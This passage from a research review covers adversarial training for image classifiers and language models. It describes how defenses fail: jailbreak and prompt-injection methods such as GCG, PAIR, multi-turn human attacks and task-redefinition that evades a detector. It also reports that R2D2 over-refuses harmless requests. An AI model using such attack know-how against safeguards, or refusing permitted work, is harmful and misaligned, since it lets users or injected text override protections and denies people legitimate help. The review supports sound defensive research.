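The size of the network, the data and the length of training may vary. At least four of the seven CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier from the 2020 audit fit this definition: those of Mądry, Hendrycks, Rice, Engstrom and their colleagues. These four lost an average of 3.5 points, almost the same as the 3.6 for all seven.

The definition excludes successes as well as failures. It excludes TRADES because TRADES changes the training loss. It also excludes the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, which lost only 2.85 points, but includes the CIFAR-100 network by Rice and colleagues, which lost nine. A looser definition that allowed other training losses would include TRADES, but also MART, which lost almost nine points.

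The pattern is largely circular if people decide case by case what counts as adversarial training, but much less so if they keep to the 2017 recipe. Some hindsight remains, because anyone choosing a definition today knows which networks held up. New networks can't fully settle the matter either, because testing before publication keeps losses to later attacks small regardless of the training method.

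### The claim covers one norm

Mądry and colleagues made a second, broader claim about their MNIST network, and that claim failed. After testing with PGD, they wrote that the network had significant resistance to ℓ2 changes, with quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which relies on the network's chosen label instead of gradients. It lowered the estimate of the median ℓ2 change needed to cause an error from more than 5 to 1.4. PGD had missed most of the errors because of the network's threshold filters. The ℓ∞ claim held up better than the ℓ2 claim, which failed even though both came from the same researchers and concerned the same network. Adversarial training's record therefore did benefit from a narrow claim.

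Schott and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one under three norms, counting an image as an error if any of their attacks succeeded:

| Norm and budget | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| ℓ0, 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

Adversarial training made the network somewhat more robust under ℓ2 but less robust under ℓ0. Fooling the adversarially trained network required changing a median of four pixels per image, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

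*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) showed that attackers didn't even need the defended network's weights. Sharma and Chen computed adversarial examples on three undefended networks, using an attack that keeps both the ℓ1 and ℓ2 size of the change small. These examples fooled the defended network on 94.5% of 1,000 digits with an average total change of 34, equivalent to turning 34 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white, and on 39.9% with a total change of 19. Some pixels changed by nearly the full range, far beyond the 0.3 limit, so the results don't refute the ℓ∞ claim, but they show that the claim doesn't cover some changes a person would consider small.

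The same is true of CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, and its accuracy under those changes was 71.0%. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between ℓ∞ changes and rotating the image by up to 30 degrees while shifting it by up to three pixels.

### Can one network resist several kinds of change?

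Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for one simple kind of data, no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. The 101-feature linear example, with one strong feature of 1 and a hundred weak ones of 0.05, shows why.

- **Using only the strong feature.** An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower it only to 0.9. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can spend all of it on this feature and turn 1 into −1.
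- **Using only the weak features.** They add up to 5. The ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum only to 3, but the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every feature by 0.1 and brings the sum to −5.

Mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't help. The weight on each weak feature must be less than 0.18 times the weight on the strong one to survive the ℓ∞ attack, but more than 0.2 times to survive the ℓ1 attack.

On real images, resisting one attack interferes less with resisting another. Tramèr and Boneh also trained CIFAR-10 networks on whichever of two attacks was stronger on each image. Robust accuracy reached 61.1% for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together, and 65.7% for ℓ∞ together with rotations and shifts. The first result is about five points below the best that a single network could have achieved if learning to resist one attack had not weakened its resistance to the other.

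But an attacker can still combine kinds of change that training included only separately. Combining a smaller rotation and shift with weaker ℓ∞ noise lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tried a wider range of attacks on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks included optimizing artificial fog or snow, warping the picture, and altering its JPEG encoding. Each network's score is its average accuracy over several attack sizes, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against the same attack. A score of 100 means the network did as well as networks trained against that attack. The table shows results for networks trained only on ℓ∞ changes.

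| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score under ℓ∞ | Average score under six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Kang and colleagues say current defenses give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems a bit harsh, since ℓ∞ training tripled the score at a budget of 4/255. But the best ℓ∞-trained networks did less than half as well as specially trained ones. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 improved the ℓ∞ score but lowered the average for the other attacks by ten points, which suggests that training had started to fit the ℓ∞ attack too closely.

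### The claim covers one budget

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network also loses accuracy sharply just beyond the 0.3 budget it was trained on. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* compares it with Binary ABS, a model that rounds pixels to black or white and then checks how well a learned model of each digit reproduces the image. At 0.3, the adversarially trained network keeps 88% accuracy and Binary ABS keeps 77%. But attacks fool the adversarially trained network on half the images by 0.34, and don't reach that rate against Binary ABS until 0.44, so a slightly larger budget would have reversed the ranking. The Binary ABS figures are less certain, because its design makes gradient attacks difficult.

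*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a similar reversal with nearest neighbors, a method that gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Nearest neighbors did about as well as the adversarially trained network up to 0.3 and much better beyond that. But the test used only FGSM. Under Schott and colleagues' full set of attacks, nearest neighbors was just 22% accurate at 0.3.

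Training on a larger budget isn't always possible. Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST network with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3 it had 91.14% accuracy under the attack used in training. At 0.4 its accuracy was 11.35% with or without an attack, the same score it would get by answering "one" to every digit. They conclude that 0.3 is the limit for this model. A larger network might go further, since Mądry and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse at 0.3 in networks that were too small.

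The choice of budget also affects how newer defenses rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two in the ℓ∞ ranking. They found only one pair that swapped places above the standard ℓ∞ budget, so most of the ℓ∞ changes presumably happen at smaller budgets.

### The cost on ordinary images

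Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, the standard network in the 2018 study classified 95% of them correctly, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% correctly. For a system that rarely faces attackers, the extra errors could easily outweigh the benefit.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more when the training budget is larger. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, a budget of 1/255 lowered it by half a point, while 32/255 lowered it by almost 16 points. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds the same trend in medical image classifiers, which had slightly lower clean accuracy when the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255.

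A larger budget rules out more of the features a network could use. In the 101-feature example, training against a budget of 0.1 removed the weak features and the margin they added on clean images. With a budget of 0.04, the weak features would still have been worth using.

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unmodified images, though better training has reduced the loss. The most robust adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench without an added component classifies 93.68% of unmodified images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% right. The gap is smaller than the eight points of 2018, but the robust network makes over twelve times as many errors on these images as the ordinary one.

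## Has adversarial training held up for language models?

Adversarial training has protected language models much less well than image classifiers. Outside researchers have broken several defenses trained on a fixed set of attacks, often with success rates close to 100%. A few defenses that compute new attacks as the model changes during training have done better against attacks like those used in training, but researchers have bypassed them with other kinds of attack.

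A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them while working for somebody else. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work.

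### Why the worst case is hard to find in text

PGD can move every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Text doesn't allow such small moves, because tokens are discrete. If an attacker can add 20 tokens to the end of a request, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible additions, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which ones would work.

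The standard way to search for adversarial prompts is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens, tries many of them, and keeps the best. With the usual settings, one attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). By comparison, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used seven PGD steps per attack. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed 20 minutes to produce one GCG attack on a model with seven billion weights.

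Text also has no natural perturbation budget. The usual image budgets are small enough that the correct answer stays the same. But changing one word of a harmful request can make it harmless, while rewriting every word can leave its meaning intact. Researchers therefore choose a limited set of changes. *MixAT* (2025) describes three such sets: rephrasing the request, adding or replacing tokens, and slightly shifting the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. Training against one set does not necessarily protect against the others.

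Even recognizing a successful attack is difficult, because someone has to judge whether a model's reply is harmful, whereas an image classifier's label is either right or wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found that the measured success rate could change by up to 30% depending on how much text the tester let the model write. Automated judges also make mistakes. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues estimated from manual checks that, in some cases, most of the "successes" their judge counted were false. Using such a judge to guide the training attack could produce prompts that fool the judge instead of the model.

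### Training on attacks found by search

Mazeika and colleagues' defense, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), is the closest of these methods to PGD adversarial training. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeats three steps:

1. Pick eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Adjust the weights to make a harmful reply less likely and a standard refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.

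For an attack prompt $x'$, a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ and a refusal $y$, the safety part of the loss is

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x') - \log\left(1 - f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')\right)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives a particular reply. GCG tries to raise the probability of $\hat{y}$, and training tries to lower it.

Reusing the prompts saves a lot of computation but weakens the attack. Over the 500 training steps, each place in the pool gets about 110 GCG steps on average, compared with 500 in a normal attack. R2D2 also restarts a fifth of the pool at intervals, so many prompts get fewer steps. The model's weights change about 22 times between one update of a prompt and the next.

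The training attack is also narrow because it targets one particular harmful reply, while a real attacker would accept many others. Adversarial logit pairing had a similar weakness on images.

R2D2 still worked well against GCG, which succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, the most robust alternatives. Mazeika and colleagues saw smaller improvements against attacks that didn't resemble GCG, and suggested that training might need to include several different attacks.

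Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) confirmed this weakness in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Their usual prompt had limited success against R2D2, even with random search to improve it. But R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts with one structure, a request followed by an added string. A prompt with a different structure succeeded 90% of the time, and random search raised that to 100%.

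R2D2 had also partly learned to react to phrasing instead of harm. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that it often refused harmless requests in the same grammatical style as its training prompts, and accepted harmful ones in another style. Standard tests of usefulness hadn't revealed the refusals because they left out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation.

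### Perturbing the numbers inside the model

Xhonneux and colleagues made the inner problem easier by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so an attack much like PGD works on them. Their method adjusts each token's embedding over ten steps, with an ℓ2 limit on the total change of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. By their count, training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

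Most of these perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real token, and most real changes to a text fall outside the budget. Two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are about 1.4 apart, so replacing one with the other is a change 14 to 28 times the size of the budget. Any protection against real prompts therefore has to extend well beyond the changes used in training.

Robustness from adversarial training did extend to some attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested models on 40 harmful requests using PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. It succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against a similar model trained with perturbed embeddings. A variant of this training stopped every attack they tried on another model. A third model given the same training without the perturbations gained no robustness, so the perturbations mattered.

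Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The significance level they give implies that they compared only about four models, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the link. For a simplified kind of language model, it derives a bound on the harm from text attacks that gets tighter as the embedding budget grows.

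Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations too. Sheshadri and colleagues used PGD to push these activations toward a harmful reply at four layers, and trained the model to refuse anyway. They combined this with embedding perturbations and tested the result on Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and activation perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
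| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Starting the model's reply for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Sheshadri and colleagues still found successful jailbreaks by hand. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) then tested latent adversarial training and three other defenses more systematically in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They gave experienced human attackers an ordinary chat interface and up to 30 minutes per attempt on each of 240 harmful requests. They also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked.

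On the three defenses with public weights, including latent adversarial training, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. Successful jailbreaks of the model with latent adversarial training took 17.3 minutes on average, longer than for any other defense. Li and colleagues caution that the human and automated tests differed in several ways. Over 90% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn of conversation, while the automated attacks used only one.

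### Training on a fixed set of attacks

Many defenses against prompt injection train the model on a fixed set of attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) built an especially weak version of this defense. They ran a set of injections against a model, then trained it only on its correct responses to the injections it had resisted. The success rate of the original injections still fell from 56% to 12%. When they used GCG to adapt the injections to the trained model, the rate rose above 50%.

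Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues describe a more careful defense in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). They took ordinary pairs of instructions and documents, inserted an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of each document, and trained models to prefer answering the real instruction over the inserted one. The simplest injections almost stopped working, and the models lost little of their usefulness on other tasks.

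Stronger attacks on the version with 70 billion weights have found many more failures. This table shows success rates on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of injections | 0.5% |
| GCG, run by Chen and colleagues | 47.1% |
| Best earlier automated attack, after tuning | 82% |
| Attack algorithm written by AI agents | 100% |

The last two figures come from *Claudini* (2026), which gave AI agents a library of existing attack algorithms and had them write better ones. The agents developed the winning algorithm on other models, and it worked on Meta-SecAlign without changes. The test settings differ somewhat across the table, but the trend is very different from that of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which lost only a few points to stronger attacks.

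Training did make GCG less effective against Meta-SecAlign than against the undefended model, where the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection isn't solved.

### The largest independent test

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, three of which relied on training against existing attacks. For each defense, they chose the attack method that seemed most promising and didn't limit its computation. One method used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose better attacks, based on which earlier ones worked. Another kept the most successful attacks and had a language model vary them. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

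The three trained defenses failed almost completely:

- **Circuit Breakers** trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful content. The reinforcement-learning attack jailbroke it 100% of the time.
- **StruQ** trains a model to treat instructions and data separately. The same attack succeeded in every case the team tested.
- **Meta-SecAlign** had a reported 2% success rate against a fixed set of injections on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks. The search attack raised that to 96%.

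*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler, in a separate study, also reached 100% attack success on both published Circuit Breakers models. They made only three changes to an embedding attack from the original evaluation. As with several image defenses, the original evaluation had used roughly the right attack but hadn't run it well enough.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed or weak set of attacks fails for language models, as it did for images. They add that meaningful robustness has come only from optimizing attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. The evidence they cite for this comes from images. They didn't test R2D2, embedding perturbations or latent adversarial training.

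Their results also show why training language models against a stronger attack would be hard. On a subset of the defenses and tasks, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Simple algorithms find adversarial images far better than people do, so PGD can supply the training examples for image models. For language models, training examples from the best automated attack would still not include many of the attacks that people can find.

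### Does this contradict the image record?

The failures of StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Zhan and colleagues' defense would be expected from the results on image networks, since none of them searched for worst-case attacks on the current model during training. They did well against simple injections, much as image networks trained on one-step attacks are highly accurate against one-step attacks.

R2D2 did badly when attackers changed the structure of the prompt, much as an MNIST image classifier trained against ℓ∞ changes did badly against ℓ1 changes. The classifier's designers could state exactly which changes their main claim covered, but a defense against jailbreaks is useful only if it covers whatever a user might type.

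Another of the twelve defenses, DataSentinel, shows that a min-max objective isn't enough by itself. It is a detector trained to catch injections designed to evade it, and its designers reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case by subtly redefining the model's task instead of openly overriding it. The detector apparently hadn't learned to recognize this kind of attack.

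None of this proves that training against a strong enough attack would make language models robust. In image models, adversarial training failed when it used weak attacks and produced lasting robustness when it used strong ones. The failure with weak attacks has recurred many times in language models. It is harder to test whether strong attacks would work, because even R2D2 used a much weaker attack in training than an adversary could run.

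Some researchers would reject the comparison with images altogether, arguing that robustness to text has no fixed worst case to optimize. Nasr and colleagues lean toward this view. They argue that real attacks on language models are open-ended and will always differ from those in training, and that testing these defenses is more like computer security than the study of adversarial images.

The argument is strongest for jailbreaks. Prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many and some prompt must be the worst, but the correct response varies among them because many are harmless and deserve an answer. Images have a similar problem when the perturbation budget is large enough to turn every picture gray. R2D2's refusals of harmless requests suggest that training a model to refuse, without clearly defining which prompts it should refuse, makes it refuse too often.

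The argument is weaker for prompt injection. The attacker controls only the outside text, and the model should follow the user's instructions regardless of any instructions in that text. An attack's success is also easier to check, because a tester can see whether the model took a forbidden action. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since a document's contents should affect its summary. But once a designer specifies a length limit and a forbidden action, the worst case is well defined, even if nobody can find it. Meta-SecAlign failed in this more favorable setting, so the lack of a fixed worst case can't be the whole explanation. The weak attack used in its training is a more likely cause.

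### Attackers that learn during training

Several defenses from 2026 use a second language model as the attacker to strengthen the training attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender in alternation with reinforcement learning. The defenders were competitive with other methods on safety and usefulness, but the attacker tended to settle on a few similar strategies, which may leave the defender open to unfamiliar ones. Methods meant to keep the attacker's wording varied didn't fix this.

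*CoER* (2026) addresses prompt injection and trains the defender against both current and earlier versions of the attacker. This could help with a problem that Balcan and colleagues found in linear models, where each round of training undid the previous one. *CoDeL* (2026) also improves the attacks and the defender over repeated rounds, and it includes clean examples in the defender's training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) first trains an attacker against a frozen model, then trains the defender on the attacks it finds. This takes less compute, but the attacks aren't updated as the defender changes.

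Other work changes how much weight each attack gets in training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the embedding attacks that the model handles worst, but this can't add attacks that the search missed.

Narrow testing makes all these methods hard to compare. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), researchers often design adversarial training for language models around a single type of attack and rarely test whether it protects against others. The three prompt injection defenses appeared between June and September 2026, so outside attackers have had at most six months to try to break them, compared with almost four years for the MNIST contest network.

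## How should a new defense be judged?

A new defense usually reaches readers with a high reported robust accuracy, before outsiders have attacked it. Readers can still judge it by asking whether it removes errors or only hides them, how strong its training attack was, what its new part adds to plain adversarial training, and whether anyone could prove its robustness claim wrong. Several defenses that seemed to beat adversarial training would have done badly on these questions, and later attacks sharply reduced those defenses' accuracy.

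### Four questions and where they come from

The most important question is whether a defense corrects wrong answers within the perturbation budget or only makes them harder to find. Adversarial examples computed without stochastic activation pruning showed that the pruning mostly hid wrong answers. Designers can test their own defenses the same way, by bypassing the new component, computing adversarial examples on the rest of the model, and trying those examples on the full system.

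If a defense trains on adversarial examples, the attack that generates them should at least be able to break an undefended version of the same network. The attack used to train thermometer encoding couldn't do that.

Designers should also report how the same network does with adversarial training but without the new part. Otherwise readers may credit the new part with robustness the network already had, as with mixup inference, or miss that it did harm, as with ME-Net. Designers should make this comparison using an attack adapted to the new part, since MeanSparse seemed to help until attackers adapted to it.

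Finally, a claim should be specific enough for someone to refute. If the defense makes random choices, the claim should state how many tries the attacker gets. A detailed and accurate claim can still describe a weak defense, as cascade adversarial training's figure of 16% did.

### RobustBench's admission rules

Croce and colleagues built some of these lessons into RobustBench. A network can join the leaderboard only if it meets three conditions:

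- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** This excludes defenses that round pixel values. An attacker can get around the rounding, but has to choose a suitable substitute for each design.
- **It gives the same output every time for the same image.** This excludes every defense that makes random choices while classifying, even randomized smoothing. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also makes "robust accuracy" ambiguous, since one image can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next.
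- **It doesn't run an optimization loop while classifying.** This excludes defenses such as Defense-GAN, which searches for the closest image its generator can produce. Computing a gradient through such a search is very difficult or very expensive.

No standard attack works reliably on the excluded designs, so someone has to write a new attack for each. Croce and colleagues left these designs out to keep the leaderboard's figures reliable. They admit that the exclusion may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

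A defense excluded from the list isn't necessarily weak. Listed scores can also be inaccurate, as when MeanSparse got onto the list with an inflated AutoAttack figure. AutoAttack warns when its result may be unreliable, and the organizers especially encourage outside attacks on networks that trigger the warning.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to produce realistic pictures by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues (2022), uses one to clean each image before an ordinary network classifies it. It first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $\eta$:

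$$x' = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels out of 255, five times the attacker's budget of 8. It seemed reasonable to expect the noise to drown out the attack and the model to rebuild a natural picture.

DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.29% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with about 66.5% for the most robust adversarially trained network in 2022. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the DiffPure figure for comparison.

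The classifier behind the purifier has almost no robustness of its own, so the defense depends on the purifier, which is also a neural network. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) proved that an attacker who follows the exact gradient through the whole system also steers the purifier toward producing pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The proof explains why such an attack can work but not how far accuracy will fall, so they had to run the attack to measure the drop, and they found two faults in earlier tests.

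One problem was inaccurate gradients. Computing an exact gradient requires going back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. BPDA avoids this by treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. That works for a mild filter, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. Kassis and colleagues instead saved the intermediate images and recomputed each step on the backward pass. Earlier implementations of this method had errors. In some, a software library rounded the time values, so the forward and backward passes probably used the denoiser at slightly different stages.

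The other fault was to purify the final adversarial image only once. Suppose each purification has a 20% chance of leading to a wrong answer. The image will then pass a single test 80% of the time. If the attacker can submit it ten times and needs only one error, the defense holds just $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the time. If the defender instead purifies ten copies and takes a majority vote, the answer is right about 97% of the time. The score therefore depends on how many times the image is purified and how the answers are counted. An adversarially trained network gives the same answer every time, so its three scores would be identical.

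This table shows the original figures for two purifiers and what Kassis and colleagues measured with AutoAttack and exact gradients, on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

| Purifier | Reported | Majority vote | One error is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 10 copies | 71.29% | 39.45% | 17.19% |
| MimicDiffusion, 128 copies | 92.67% | 25.78% | 2.73% |

MimicDiffusion generates its image from noise alone and uses the input only to guide the process. The original test ignored that guidance when computing gradients, so the attack had almost no useful gradient to follow. The last column is a harsher test of MimicDiffusion because the attacker gets 128 chances.

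Kassis and colleagues write that purification collapses, which fits the results in the last column better than the majority-vote results. An ordinary network would have scored close to zero, so DiffPure's 39.45% shows that purification adds some robustness. Kassis and colleagues also found that voting over more copies adds more. But the 2017 contest network scores higher, at 44.04%, and the best adversarially trained network scores 73.71%.

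Attacks designed for purifiers did little better than plain AutoAttack once both had exact gradients. On DiffPure, the best of them lowered the majority-vote score by another 1.17 points, or three images.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels. It left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with voting. This result is weak evidence for adversarial training over purification, because the attack limits how different the image looks instead of using the ℓ∞ budget, and it also reduced an adversarially trained network to 0.78%. Under the same attack, *TARO* (2026) measured 0% accuracy for standard diffusion purifiers and much higher accuracy for its own new purifier. The new purifier's accuracy needs the same outside testing that lowered DiffPure's figure.

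Accuracy also fell well below the original claims in other re-evaluations of purification. Lee and Kim (2023) lowered the accuracy of GDMP, a purifier similar to DiffPure, to 24.53%, and Kassis and colleagues got 19.53% under the same kind of single-copy test. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate of 45.83% from another team that challenged the original evaluation of diffusion purifiers. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a limited attack on a purifier with only nine denoising steps left 14.1% worst-case accuracy. Although that test started with only 64 images, it took two A100 graphics cards two days, which helps explain why weak tests persist.

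In July 2026, *AMRM-Pure* noted that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models and cited evidence that PGD, averaged over random draws, tests them better. It still used AutoAttack, with full gradients, to compare its new purifier with adversarial training.

Purifiers have also lost accuracy when protecting AI agents that view pages as images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), an attack designed with knowledge of the defense lowered accuracy from 45% to 30% for one diffusion purifier, SSNI, and from 25% to 10% for another, DiffCAP. The test covered only 20 pages, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. On 60 pages, accuracy with simple JPEG compression fell from 40% to 8.3%.

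Purification is one of a group of methods called adaptive test-time defenses, which do extra computation on each input, such as optimizing the image or adjusting the network's weights before producing an output. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None was significantly more robust than a fixed network, and some made the underlying network less robust.

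### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and feeds them all into one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. The designers reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The basic version used no adversarial training and needed only one pass through the network per image.

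They also had an unusual argument that the robustness was real. When they started from a blank image and optimized it so that the network would classify it as a cat, cat-like features appeared. This often happens with adversarially trained networks, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like noise. The result also suggested that an attacker could optimize through the whole defense.

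Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed the argument was wrong. They trained the defense with its public code and attacked 100 images from each dataset at 8/255. In the table, each row after plain PGD adds another change to the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
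| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from bypassing CrossMax, one part of the defense. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's other scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. Each class's final score is its third-highest result. For any given image, this score depends on at most two layers, so its gradient contains no information about the others. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version, and tried the resulting images on the original defense.

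The CIFAR-10 comparison starts from 61.8%, not 72%, because the designers had not released their larger models. Some of those models also used adversarial training, so they may have more real robustness than the version Zhang and colleagues attacked.

A simple check would have exposed the weak test in advance. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A good attack should then succeed every time. The original evaluation's attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defense were poor evidence of robustness.

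Fort found a bug in the first version of the attackers' report. Each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, which allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program that tests only the original defense.

### Reading a defense from September 2026

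Habibi and colleagues' defense, Oscillatory Predictive Learning, uses neither adversarial training nor purification. Its network consists of oscillators, small arrows of fixed length that rotate and pull their neighbors into alignment. The idea is that if an attack disturbs a few arrows, the others may pull them back. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. It reportedly reaches 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any adversarially trained network, with 1/358 of the training computation of a leading one.

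The claim is specific enough to be proven wrong, because Habibi and colleagues give the norm, the budget of 8/255, the attack settings and the variation across five trained networks, and they provide code.

Habibi and colleagues also report results without each new part. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 0.31% robust accuracy, and adding only the predictive training didn't help. Adding only the oscillators gave 64.98%, and adding both gave 76.63%. Almost all the measured robustness therefore depends on the oscillators. But these tests can't show whether the oscillators remove errors or make them hard to find, since either would raise the score. They also didn't adversarially train the same network, so their comparison with adversarial training is between networks with different architectures and training data, tested with different attacks.

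The strength of the training attack doesn't matter here because there was none. Nothing in the training directly lowers the worst-case loss, so the whole case for the defense rests on how well Habibi and colleagues tested it. Their tests gave these results:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack's version for random defenses, 20 draws | 76.63% |
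| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws | 76.10% |
| PGD examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

In the last row, attacks that never used the defended network's gradients lowered its accuracy by six points more than attacks that did, so the gradient attacks must have missed some errors. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the network's robust accuracy further. Their own result already puts it at 70.59% or less, below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network.

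Square Attack's poor result is weak evidence that the gradients are useful, because randomness also weakens gradient-free attacks, as Croce and colleagues note.

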